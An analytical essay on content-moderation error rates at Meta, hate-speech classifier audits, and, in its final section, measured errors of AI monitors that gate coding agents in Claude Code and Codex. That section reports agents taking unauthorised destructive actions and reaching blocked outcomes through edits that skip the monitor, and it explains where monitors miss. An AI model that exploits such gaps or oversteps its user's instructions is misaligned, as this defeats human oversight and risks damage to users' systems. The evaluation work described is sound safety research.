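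This calculation assumes that all the figures cover the same kinds of removals, and they probably don't. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 570,000 a day. If that was a tenth of the earlier level, Meta had been making nearly 6 million mistakes a day. That is hard to square with its statement that it removed "millions" of items a day in December 2024 and got one or two in ten wrong. Perhaps the later count includes spam, which the December estimate partly left out. Wrongful removals very likely fell, but it's unclear by how much, and much of the drop probably came from removing less.

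The precision figures are better evidence than the percentage drops because they come from samples of removed content rather than from appeals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people sometimes judge the same item, and a third settles disagreements. But the figures don't cover violations that the company missed.

#### Did Meta miss more violations?

Violent and graphic content on Facebook increased in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the increase to changes the company had made to reduce mistakes, an unusually direct admission that fewer wrongful removals came with more missed violations. Meta responded with measures such as better enforcement guidance.

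It is hard to tell how much more prevalent violating content became. Reported prevalence roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026, but Meta attributes only part of the early increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It attributes the rise in the third quarter of 2025 largely to retrained reviewers, who labelled more of the sampled content as violating. If that is right, the earlier figures were too low. Meta could settle this by having the retrained reviewers relabel some of the 2024 samples.

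For most other kinds of content, prevalence stayed about the same in the first half of 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. But stable prevalence doesn't prove that Meta's misses didn't increase. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so they don't add to prevalence. Prevalence also depends on how much harmful content people post and how many others see it before Meta acts. If Meta stopped removing a million insults that hardly anyone read, its misses would rise by a million, but prevalence would barely change.

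Waiting for reports also has a drawback, because somebody has to see a post before they can report it. Across a range of policies, Meta found a smaller share of violations before a user did. Social Media Today noted that automated detection of bullying and harassment fell by 12% and asked whether Meta was now letting more of it happen. It also reported Meta's explanation that the company had scaled back detection that produced many false positives. That explanation may be true and more abuse may still be getting through, because a filter that wrongly removes many jokes may also catch real abuse.

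### Meta automates more in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would give more of this work to advanced AI systems. Unlike a higher threshold, a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, and Meta says it now has one. According to Meta, in an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta later said that across its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

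These figures are averages from Meta's own tests, so results could have worsened for particular languages or rules despite the 13% improvement overall. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that some teams have half the staff they used to (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

The latest official figures don't show that moderation got worse overall. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision is about the same on Facebook as in late 2025 and higher on Instagram. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% over the first half of the year, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had planned to use AI to measure prevalence by then, so some of the violations its enforcement misses may also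 be missing from the figures.

#### Wrongful account bans

Meta's precision figures cover removed content, so they don't measure how often it bans accounts by mistake. Most of the evidence on bans comes from the people affected.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes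 both cases and reports that more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence against the new systems, but they still show that the appeals process failed to correct the older tools' mistakes.

It is disputed whether people or software decide such appeals. Meta stated in March that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing CBC, reports that in September a Toronto woman, Jasmine Ault, learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. A person may have looked at her account in those few minutes, or software may have rejected the appeal before anyone saw it. Either way, she had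 little opportunity to explain herself, and she said she could reach only chatbots afterwards.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments when it took its first case about a permanently disabled account. Many commenters said that they could not appeal or had never received an explanation, and many denied Meta's accusation that they had posted child exploitation material. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed with the ban because the Instagram user had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But it raised concerns about due process and called for changes, including letting users give written reasons for an appeal and having people review borderline cases first.

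The same case also involved serious misses. Meta did not act on either threat until the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff removed a post that insulted her but left the two threats up, finding them only when the matter came back a second time. An account can therefore go from too little enforcement to the harshest penalty. The Board pointed out that Instagram has almost no penalties in between, since short of a permanent ban Meta mainly stops users from broadcasting live, which many never do.

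#### Restrictions during elections

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition protesting against President Trump, during a national day of action about early voting. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the suspension began. Meta first said that very frequent posting can trigger its automated systems. The next day, it said that its network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts. If the second explanation is correct, the mistake had nothing to do with how well language models judge posts.

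In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his reach before the October election. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that an electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta denied favouring either and blamed technical errors, but prosecutors were not satisfied because the errors differed between the candidates. Lula's opponent later complained of unfair treatment too. Meta promised the court, among other measures, that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta also blamed its automated systems for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate's page.

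Case reports like these show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. If a platform bans a million accounts and 1% of the bans are wrong, 10,000 people have been wrongly banned, which is enough for many news stories. If the platform halves its error rate, there will still be 5,000 such people and probably just as many articles. Journalists are also more likely to hear from people with large followings. And as Meta tells more people that AI is judging them, more of them may blame AI for a ban that an older system or a person imposed.

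### Who noticed the errors, and how quickly?

| | YouTube, 2020 | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | Rose | Fell, by an uncertain amount | No general rise in the published figures, which leave out account bans |
| Misses | Not measured | Rose for graphic content on Facebook | Prevalence fell for nudity on Facebook and rose for graphic content |
| Who noticed | YouTube expected the errors, and users appealed | Meta, from samples of what people viewed | Users, journalists, campaigns and a court |
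| Correction | 161,000 videos reinstated in one quarter | Graphic content fell in late 2025, then rose again | About 90 minutes for No Kings, and only after press attention for Rodney |

People notice at once when they lose an account, but missed violations can increase for months undetected. Meta found the increase in graphic content only because it regularly samples what people view. YouTube's 2020 announcement included no such measure, so the public could observe only the error that got worse, wrongful removals.

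In 2026, how quickly platforms corrected mistakes seems to have depended heavily on who the user was. No Kings got its account back the same afternoon, and Brazilian presidential campaigns were promised contact with a person within two hours, which ordinary users are not offered. YouTube's approach in 2020 was arguably fairer, because the company prepared for more appeals and withheld the penalty that would have hurt creators most.

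### When similar software checks its own mistakes

A second review is useful only if it can reach a different answer. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrongful bans, and the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the first system. If it confirms 10% of the bans, it overturns 900. Now suppose half of the bans came from something both systems misread in the same way, such as a slang word or a family photo. The second reviewer confirms all 500 of those and 10% of the rest, so it overturns only 450. In general, if *s* is the share of mistakes with a common cause and *e* is the second reviewer's error rate on the others, the share of wrongful bans that survive is *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*.

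Similar software is likely to have a high *s*, because it may share training data, instructions and underlying models with the system it checks. If it also sees the same evidence, even a much better model may not help. In Rodney's case, any competent classifier would have found forbidden material on her account if the hackers had posted it. Her explanation and documents contained the fact that would have cleared her, which was that somebody else controlled the account. To get the case right, a second reviewer had to read those and be able to act on them.

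Shared mistakes also make the appeals record look better. In the example, reversals drop from 900 to 450 although the number of wrongful bans is the same. These mistakes can also affect later decisions, because platforms train their classifiers on reviewers' decisions. If software decides the appeals, each wrongful ban it upholds may become a training example labeled as a correct ban.

Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. The staff who first reviewed the journalist's complaint overlooked two death threats. A slower, more capable model that can read the user's explanation might well do better than a hurried person who can't. A platform could test this by putting bans it knows to be wrong through its appeals process and counting how many the second reviewer overturns.

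## Tests on content whose correct answer is known

Outsiders can also test moderation by choosing a set of posts, deciding beforehand which ones break the rules, and counting how many the system gets wrong. Because every post has a fixed answer, the test measures both how often the system flags acceptable posts and how often it misses violations, including those nobody would report. But people have to supply the answers, and they often disagree. Most of the tests described here concern hate speech, so their results may not apply to spam or fraud.

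Much of this work builds on the method in *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). A single accuracy figure doesn't show where a system fails, so *HateCheck* uses 29 separate tests, each for one kind of hateful or harmless content. For example, a system should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza" (*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, 2023). Other tests check whether a system wrongly flags people who quote hate speech to condemn it.

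### Five commercial tools

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such audit of commercial tools. It tested five services that score text for websites, using about 5 million queries in 2024 and four labelled sets of English text. The table shows the results for two of the sets: 50,000 comments from Civil Comments, where the hostility is mostly explicit, and 33,000 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where it is often only implied.

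| Service | Explicit: false positive rate | Explicit: false negative rate | Implied: false positive rate | Implied: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw unit) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

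Every service missed far more of the implied hostility than of the explicit hostility. Amazon made fewer errors of both kinds than Microsoft on both sets, so its classifier was better at this task and not just set to a different threshold. Google missed very little explicit hostility, but only because it flagged more than half of the harmless content.

Some of the misses come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of implied insults, Perspective flagged 1.2% of harmless statements and missed 75.4% of hateful ones. But when a hateful statement was paired at random with a harmless one, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more insults.

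Hartmann and colleagues mainly used a version of this second measure to compare targeted groups. A score of 50% is no better than chance. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's tool scored 71% for statements about women but 49% for statements about LGBTQ people. Google's scored 76% for women and 41% for disabled people, while OpenAI's scored between 82% and 93% for all eight groups. Some samples are small, such as the 202 statements about women.

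The most extreme result was for statements about Jewish people. Google's tool flagged 385 of 400 statements. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

To test whether group names caused such errors, the researchers changed only those names in each sentence. Replacing "straight" with "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tools probably learned this from their training data. In one of the labelled sets, 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for minority groups were hateful, so a classifier trained on similar text would learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate.

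### Why the same system makes both errors

Twitch, a live-streaming platform, offers channel owners a chat filter called AutoMod. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested the live tool by sending over 107,000 comments to private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and blocked 16% of the harmless ones. On two sets of implied hate speech, it caught only 6% and 7%.

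The researchers then took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs. AutoMod blocked all 110 edited comments.

The researchers also had a language model write harmless sentences containing 20 sensitive phrases, for instance to educate or encourage people. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twenty phrases are too few to estimate how often AutoMod wrongly blocks such sentences in ordinary chat, but the results show that it can violate Twitch's own policy almost every time in a particular kind of case.

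The commercial tools made similar mistakes. Two of the auditors read 928 harmless statements that the tools had flagged and 1,086 hateful ones they had missed, and sorted them by apparent cause. The ranges below cover the five tools and give shares of each tool's errors, not error rates for each kind of content.

| Harmless statements flagged | Share | Hateful statements missed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
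| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 9–35% | Implied hostility | 19–28% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6–27% | Hostility that reads like a neutral description | 15–22% |
| Slur in a non-hateful context | 5–23% | Unfamiliar name for the targeted group | 8–15% |
| Reply that opposes hate speech | 6–9% | Hostility in positive words | 4–9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0–10% | Unusual spelling | 0–3% |

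A person who reclaims a slur, quotes an insult or describes abuse uses the same words as an attacker, while someone who implies that a group is inferior may use no offensive words. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know who is speaking, to whom and why, and the post often doesn't contain that information. AutoMod did not even use the surrounding chat. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

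This kind of error limits how much a platform can reduce mistakes by moving the threshold. If the classifier gives a reclaimed slur a higher score than a politely worded insult, any threshold low enough to catch the insult will also remove the slur.

### Languages and dialects

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the original tests to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Native speakers wrote the 36,582 test cases. The set leaves out reclaimed slurs, one of the most common subjects of dispute in English, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

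*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measures how classifiers perform on what people ordinarily post, which handwritten cases can't show. It uses samples from all the public tweets of a single day in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's rules at the time. The table shows how well the best available conventional classifier did in each language. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.003, because only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The last column measures agreement between annotators, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete agreement).

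| Language | Average precision | Agreement between annotators (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Portuguese | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| German | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| English | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Indonesian | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Turkish | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The three non-European languages come last, but English is also in the lower half, so the amount of available training text can't fully explain the pattern. Human disagreement doesn't explain it either, since the annotators agreed most about Turkish, where the software was nearly useless, and least about Spanish, where it did comparatively well.

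Results also vary by country within a language. The best classifier scored 0.28 on English tweets from India and 0.05 on those from Nigeria. These samples are less representative because only about a quarter of users gave a location that the researchers could use.

For smaller languages, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points to AfriHate, a collection of posts in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers. Performance again depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also notes that some communities in the Global South have suffered from both errors, with real abuse left unmoderated and harmless posts removed because of a keyword. Data collected language by language works even less well for people who mix languages in one post or write one language in another's script.

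There is less evidence on dialects. In the audit of the five commercial tools, between 1% and 7% of false positives were attributed to dialects such as African American English. If the test set contained only a few posts in dialect, that share could be small even if the tools flagged nearly all of them, so it doesn't show that dialect speakers are rarely affected.

### Did the platform act?

Tonneau and colleagues looked up their labelled tweets again five months later to find out how much hate speech Twitter had removed. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, so Twitter's recall for hate speech was at most about 20%, not counting anything it removed in the ten minutes before the researchers collected the tweets. The true figure is probably lower, because users deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's decision, removed only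 8.6%.

Tweets that all three annotators considered hateful were no more likely to be gone than tweets that only one did, so the misses were not mainly borderline cases. Tweets with violent hate speech were no more likely to disappear either. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, so Twitter could remove some kinds of content much more consistently. Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but the researchers mostly blame the earlier management, because its moderation team stayed for about the first month and even blatant calls for violence remained up.

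Campaign groups test platforms more directly by submitting ads that break the rules. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Eko submitted ads that called for violence against Jews and Muslims, among other things. X approved all of them and Meta approved half, according to Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany*. Kowatek's *Meta, X approved ads containing violent anti-Muslim, antisemitic hate speech* gives the number as ten per platform. With only ten ads, Meta's result would be consistent with a long-run approval rate from 19% to 81%.

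In October 2024, another group, Global Witness, submitted eight ads with election misinformation. TikTok approved four and Facebook approved one (Fortune, 2024). In five earlier investigations, Facebook did not reject any ads containing hate speech or election disinformation, according to Global Witness.

The companies object that the ads never ran. According to Global Witness' *Irish government must hold Big Tech to account*, Meta replied that it checks ads before and after they go live. The groups are right to withdraw their ads before anyone can see them, but this means the tests can't show whether a later check would have caught them.

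These tests also measure only how often platforms approve content they should reject, not how often they reject content they should approve. A platform that rejected every ad would get a perfect result. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* reports that YouTube rejected all of the deceptive ads in a 20-ad test in 2022. YouTube may have judged those ads accurately, or it may just have been strict about political ads in general. Testers could find out by also submitting harmless ads on the same subjects.

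### Large language models as moderators

On the sample of real tweets, GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate speech only by also flagging a great many tweets that weren't hateful. Language models can follow a written policy and might understand context better than older classifiers. In this test, GPT-5.1's instructions defined hate speech, but it saw each tweet by itself.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems based on language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post, and in about 59% of the posts a majority of them considered the slur reclaimed. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions. Agreement with the community's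 judgment ranged from slightly below chance to a κ of 0.30, and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use, a false positive rate of 100%. Its overall accuracy of 37% implies that it missed about 10% of the derogatory uses. Because it flagged almost everything, this low miss rate is weak evidence that it can recognise abuse. However, its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

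Changing the instructions helped some models, but not always by improving their judgment. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Overall performance improved because the model had been flagging too much. But lower scores for derogatory posts make the model more likely to miss them, much as raising the threshold for flagging would.

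The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The community members judged each post assuming its author belonged to their community, but the basic instructions didn't tell the models to assume this. The longer instructions did, and with them two of the general-purpose models agreed with the community less. For the other models, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from a better definition and how much from being told to assume the author was a community member.

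The models in these tests are all old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may be considerably better. But even a more capable model can't determine who wrote a post unless the platform provides that information.

### Whose answer is correct?

A test can count a correct decision as an error if the label is wrong. The auditors of the commercial tools judged that 7–12% of the supposed misses they reviewed weren't hateful, and that 2–13% of the supposed false positives were. They were unsure about another 9–18%. Their agreement with each other was also limited, with a κ of about 0.6.

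Labeling errors on this scale are too small to explain the worst results. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. If 11% of those misses were actually harmless, the share the auditors found for Perspective, its corrected false negative rate would still be about 73%. Small differences between two tools are less reliable, because a different group of annotators could reverse them.

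Some testers avoid the problem by using only posts on which all annotators agree. Hartmann and colleagues did this for Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Amazon's good results on explicit hostility therefore come from relatively clear cases, while a platform also has to decide disputed ones.

The annotators may also have applied a different rule from the one the platform enforces. A rude comment about a politician may be labeled toxic in a test set but allowed under a platform's hate speech policy. Leaving it up then counts as a miss on the test, even though the platform was right to do so under its policy. The Twitter labels are more useful in this respect because they follow the company's own policy.

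### From a test set to a real platform

Test sets usually contain about as many hateful posts as harmless ones, which makes a tool's precision look far better than it would be in use. With equal numbers of each, Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments give a precision of 92%. If the same tool checked 100,000 tweets, of which 290 were hateful, as in the Twitter sample, it would catch about 267 of the hateful tweets and flag about 7,500 harmless ones. Its precision would be 3%. The real result might be better, because most ordinary tweets are easier to recognise as harmless than the comments in a test set. But the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.3% for half of the flagged tweets to be hateful.

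The tools that outsiders can test also differ from the systems that large platforms run. A website that buys a commercial service chooses its own threshold and may send doubtful cases to human reviewers. A large platform can use the author's history and the rest of the conversation, which none of the commercial tools received. Even on Twitch, some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod, apparently because a separate filter had caught them.

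A classifier that is too imprecise to remove posts on its own can still help people find hateful ones. In the Twitter sample, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. For every 100,000 tweets, reviewers would have to read 3,200 to find about 145 hateful ones, so more than 95% of what they read would not be hateful. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review and estimated that Twitter's reported staff could have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate speech. Preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

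## Measured errors of AI monitors that check AI agents

Researchers test AI monitors much as they test content classifiers. They collect actions, decide which ones the monitor should block, and count its mistakes. Most of the evidence concerns auto mode, the monitoring system in Claude Code. Its published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%, and much of that variation comes from differences in which actions the monitor checks and what information it gets.

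### How auto mode reaches a decision

In auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip the monitor. Anthropic exempts the edits because programmers can review them later with version control, software that records changes to a project. Commands on the user's list of permitted commands also skip the monitor. However, Anthropic tries to suspend any permission broad enough to cover arbitrary code, because such a permission would exempt the most dangerous commands. The monitor checks nearly everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

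The monitor is a language model with written instructions. These list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or sending internal data to outsiders, and allow some exceptions. Under the instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own initiative is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The fast first stage outputs only yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second stage reasons about anything the first one flags. Neither stage receives the agent's commentary or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the results because an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Without the results, the monitor often can't check facts. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", for example, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the ID.

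When Anthropic tried adding the commentary and the results, the monitor became worse at recognising actions that overstepped the user's wishes. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked things users had plainly requested. More recently, Anthropic has given the monitor a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command might discard unsaved work.

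The agent can look for a safer route after a block, so a false positive usually results in one retry. If repeated blocks trigger a handover to the user and no user is available, the system ends the session.

### Anthropic's own error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published tests on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using, 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

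| | False positive rate, real traffic | Miss rate, real overstepping actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also cancels about 11% of the correct blocks on overstepping actions, which raises misses from 6.6% to 17%.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. The 0.4% false positive rate means about 40 mistakes among 10,000 actions, and chance would rarely move it outside the range from 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases. If the monitor missed 9 of them, the long-run rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have averaged several runs.

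The 52 cases also include only dangerous actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. They leave out overstepping that nobody noticed, just as an appeals record leaves out wrongful removals that nobody contests. The monitor may do worse on this subtler overstepping.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, something the user never mentioned. The monitor can also treat approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

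Even with a low false positive rate, the chance of a wrongful block grows over a long session. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session records at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 contain at least one block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the monitor checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. The Gusto figure could therefore arise even if no agent there ever attempted anything dangerous.

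In adversarial tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

### The monitor compared with people

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when Anthropic launched auto mode as an option, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve every file change and shell command. To measure how well people do this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and published the results in August 2026. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

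| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester alongside the monitor would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor and the testers apparently found some of the same commands hard to recognise, so a human check would not be fully independent of this monitor.

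Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. In real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than the experiment, because most prompts concern harmless commands that people are right to approve.

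The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They knew they were under evaluation, but not for what. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the results supported its decision to make that product the default. The study covers only one of the two errors, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor blocked. A monitor that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

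Even users who were four times as careful with their own code would catch about 54% of such commands, far fewer than the monitor did.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

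Whether a monitor with these error rates is an improvement depends on what it replaces. In its March post, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every command. By June, about a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with checks switched off. But the new default also applies to careful users, and a later release extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck interviewed a Gusto engineer who checks each command by hand when working on the company's production infrastructure.

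### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

Codex's monitor, Auto-review, judges only requests to leave the sandbox, an area where the agent can edit files and run commands but can't freely reach the network or the rest of the computer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which denied 7. Codex then found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

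| OpenAI's measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that the monitor approved | 99.1% |
| All actions that went ahead, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Artificial overstepping actions that the monitor denied | 90.3% |
| Artificial prompt injections that the monitor denied | 99.3% |

The 99.1% figure comes from requests that employees had approved. The monitor blocked the other 0.9%, which is the false positive rate if every approval was right. But if OpenAI's employees approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of those blocks were correct. The 99.93% figure is higher only because it includes thousands of actions that the monitor never checked, much as Meta's headline error rate includes all the posts that Meta left alone.

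A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, though OpenAI says the monitor allowed the additional cases mainly because they weren't serious enough to block. All of these dangerous cases are at least partly artificial, because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few. The miss rates of about 10% here and 17% at Anthropic therefore don't show that OpenAI's monitor is better.

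The two monitors also receive different information. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the monitor sees the results of earlier commands and can look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Users who disagree with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review then checks the action again, with the user's approval as new evidence, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. This is similar to an appeal in which the user supplies missing context, except that the same software decides both times.

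### Fewer false alarms in code review

OpenAI made an explicit choice between the two errors for another tool, which comments on proposed code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they put precision before recall because developers will bypass a checker that is slow or noisy. They wanted comments that maximise the following value:

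P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct comment can therefore still be worse than no comment. For example, pointing out a spelling mistake in someone's private research notes takes the reader's time and prevents almost no harm.

OpenAI has the opposite priority for the automated checks it uses in training its coding models. It wants these to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts that they will be over-sensitive. The company concluded that one checker should not do both jobs.

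Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because a developer may follow a mistaken suggestion or ignore a correct one. Stronger evidence comes from giving an earlier model access to the whole codebase and letting it run the code, which uncovered more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Better information reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold could not have done. Missing a problem is also less serious in code review than for a monitor that approves or blocks an agent's actions, because a missed bug may still be found before anyone uses the program.

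### Deliberately ambiguous requests

Outside researchers have tested auto mode on much harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old code branches. Some requests name a single target, while others give only a range of ticket numbers that also matches things the agent must leave alone. An answer key lists the targets the agent may touch.

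The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with the answer key. A person checked 50 of the model's judgments and agreed with 44.

| | Unauthorised actions | Miss rate | Authorised actions | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |
| Actions that the monitor checked | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| Edits that skipped the monitor | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |

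The monitor blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones. On these tasks, whether it blocked an action was practically unrelated to whether the action was authorised.

Over a third of the actions never reached the monitor. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it often edited the file that listed the jobs, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the monitor. The test environment made this unusually easy, because files in the folder stood in for the real jobs and services. On many systems, editing such a list wouldn't cancel anything. But some companies control live services through project files, and for them the exemption could be a serious gap.

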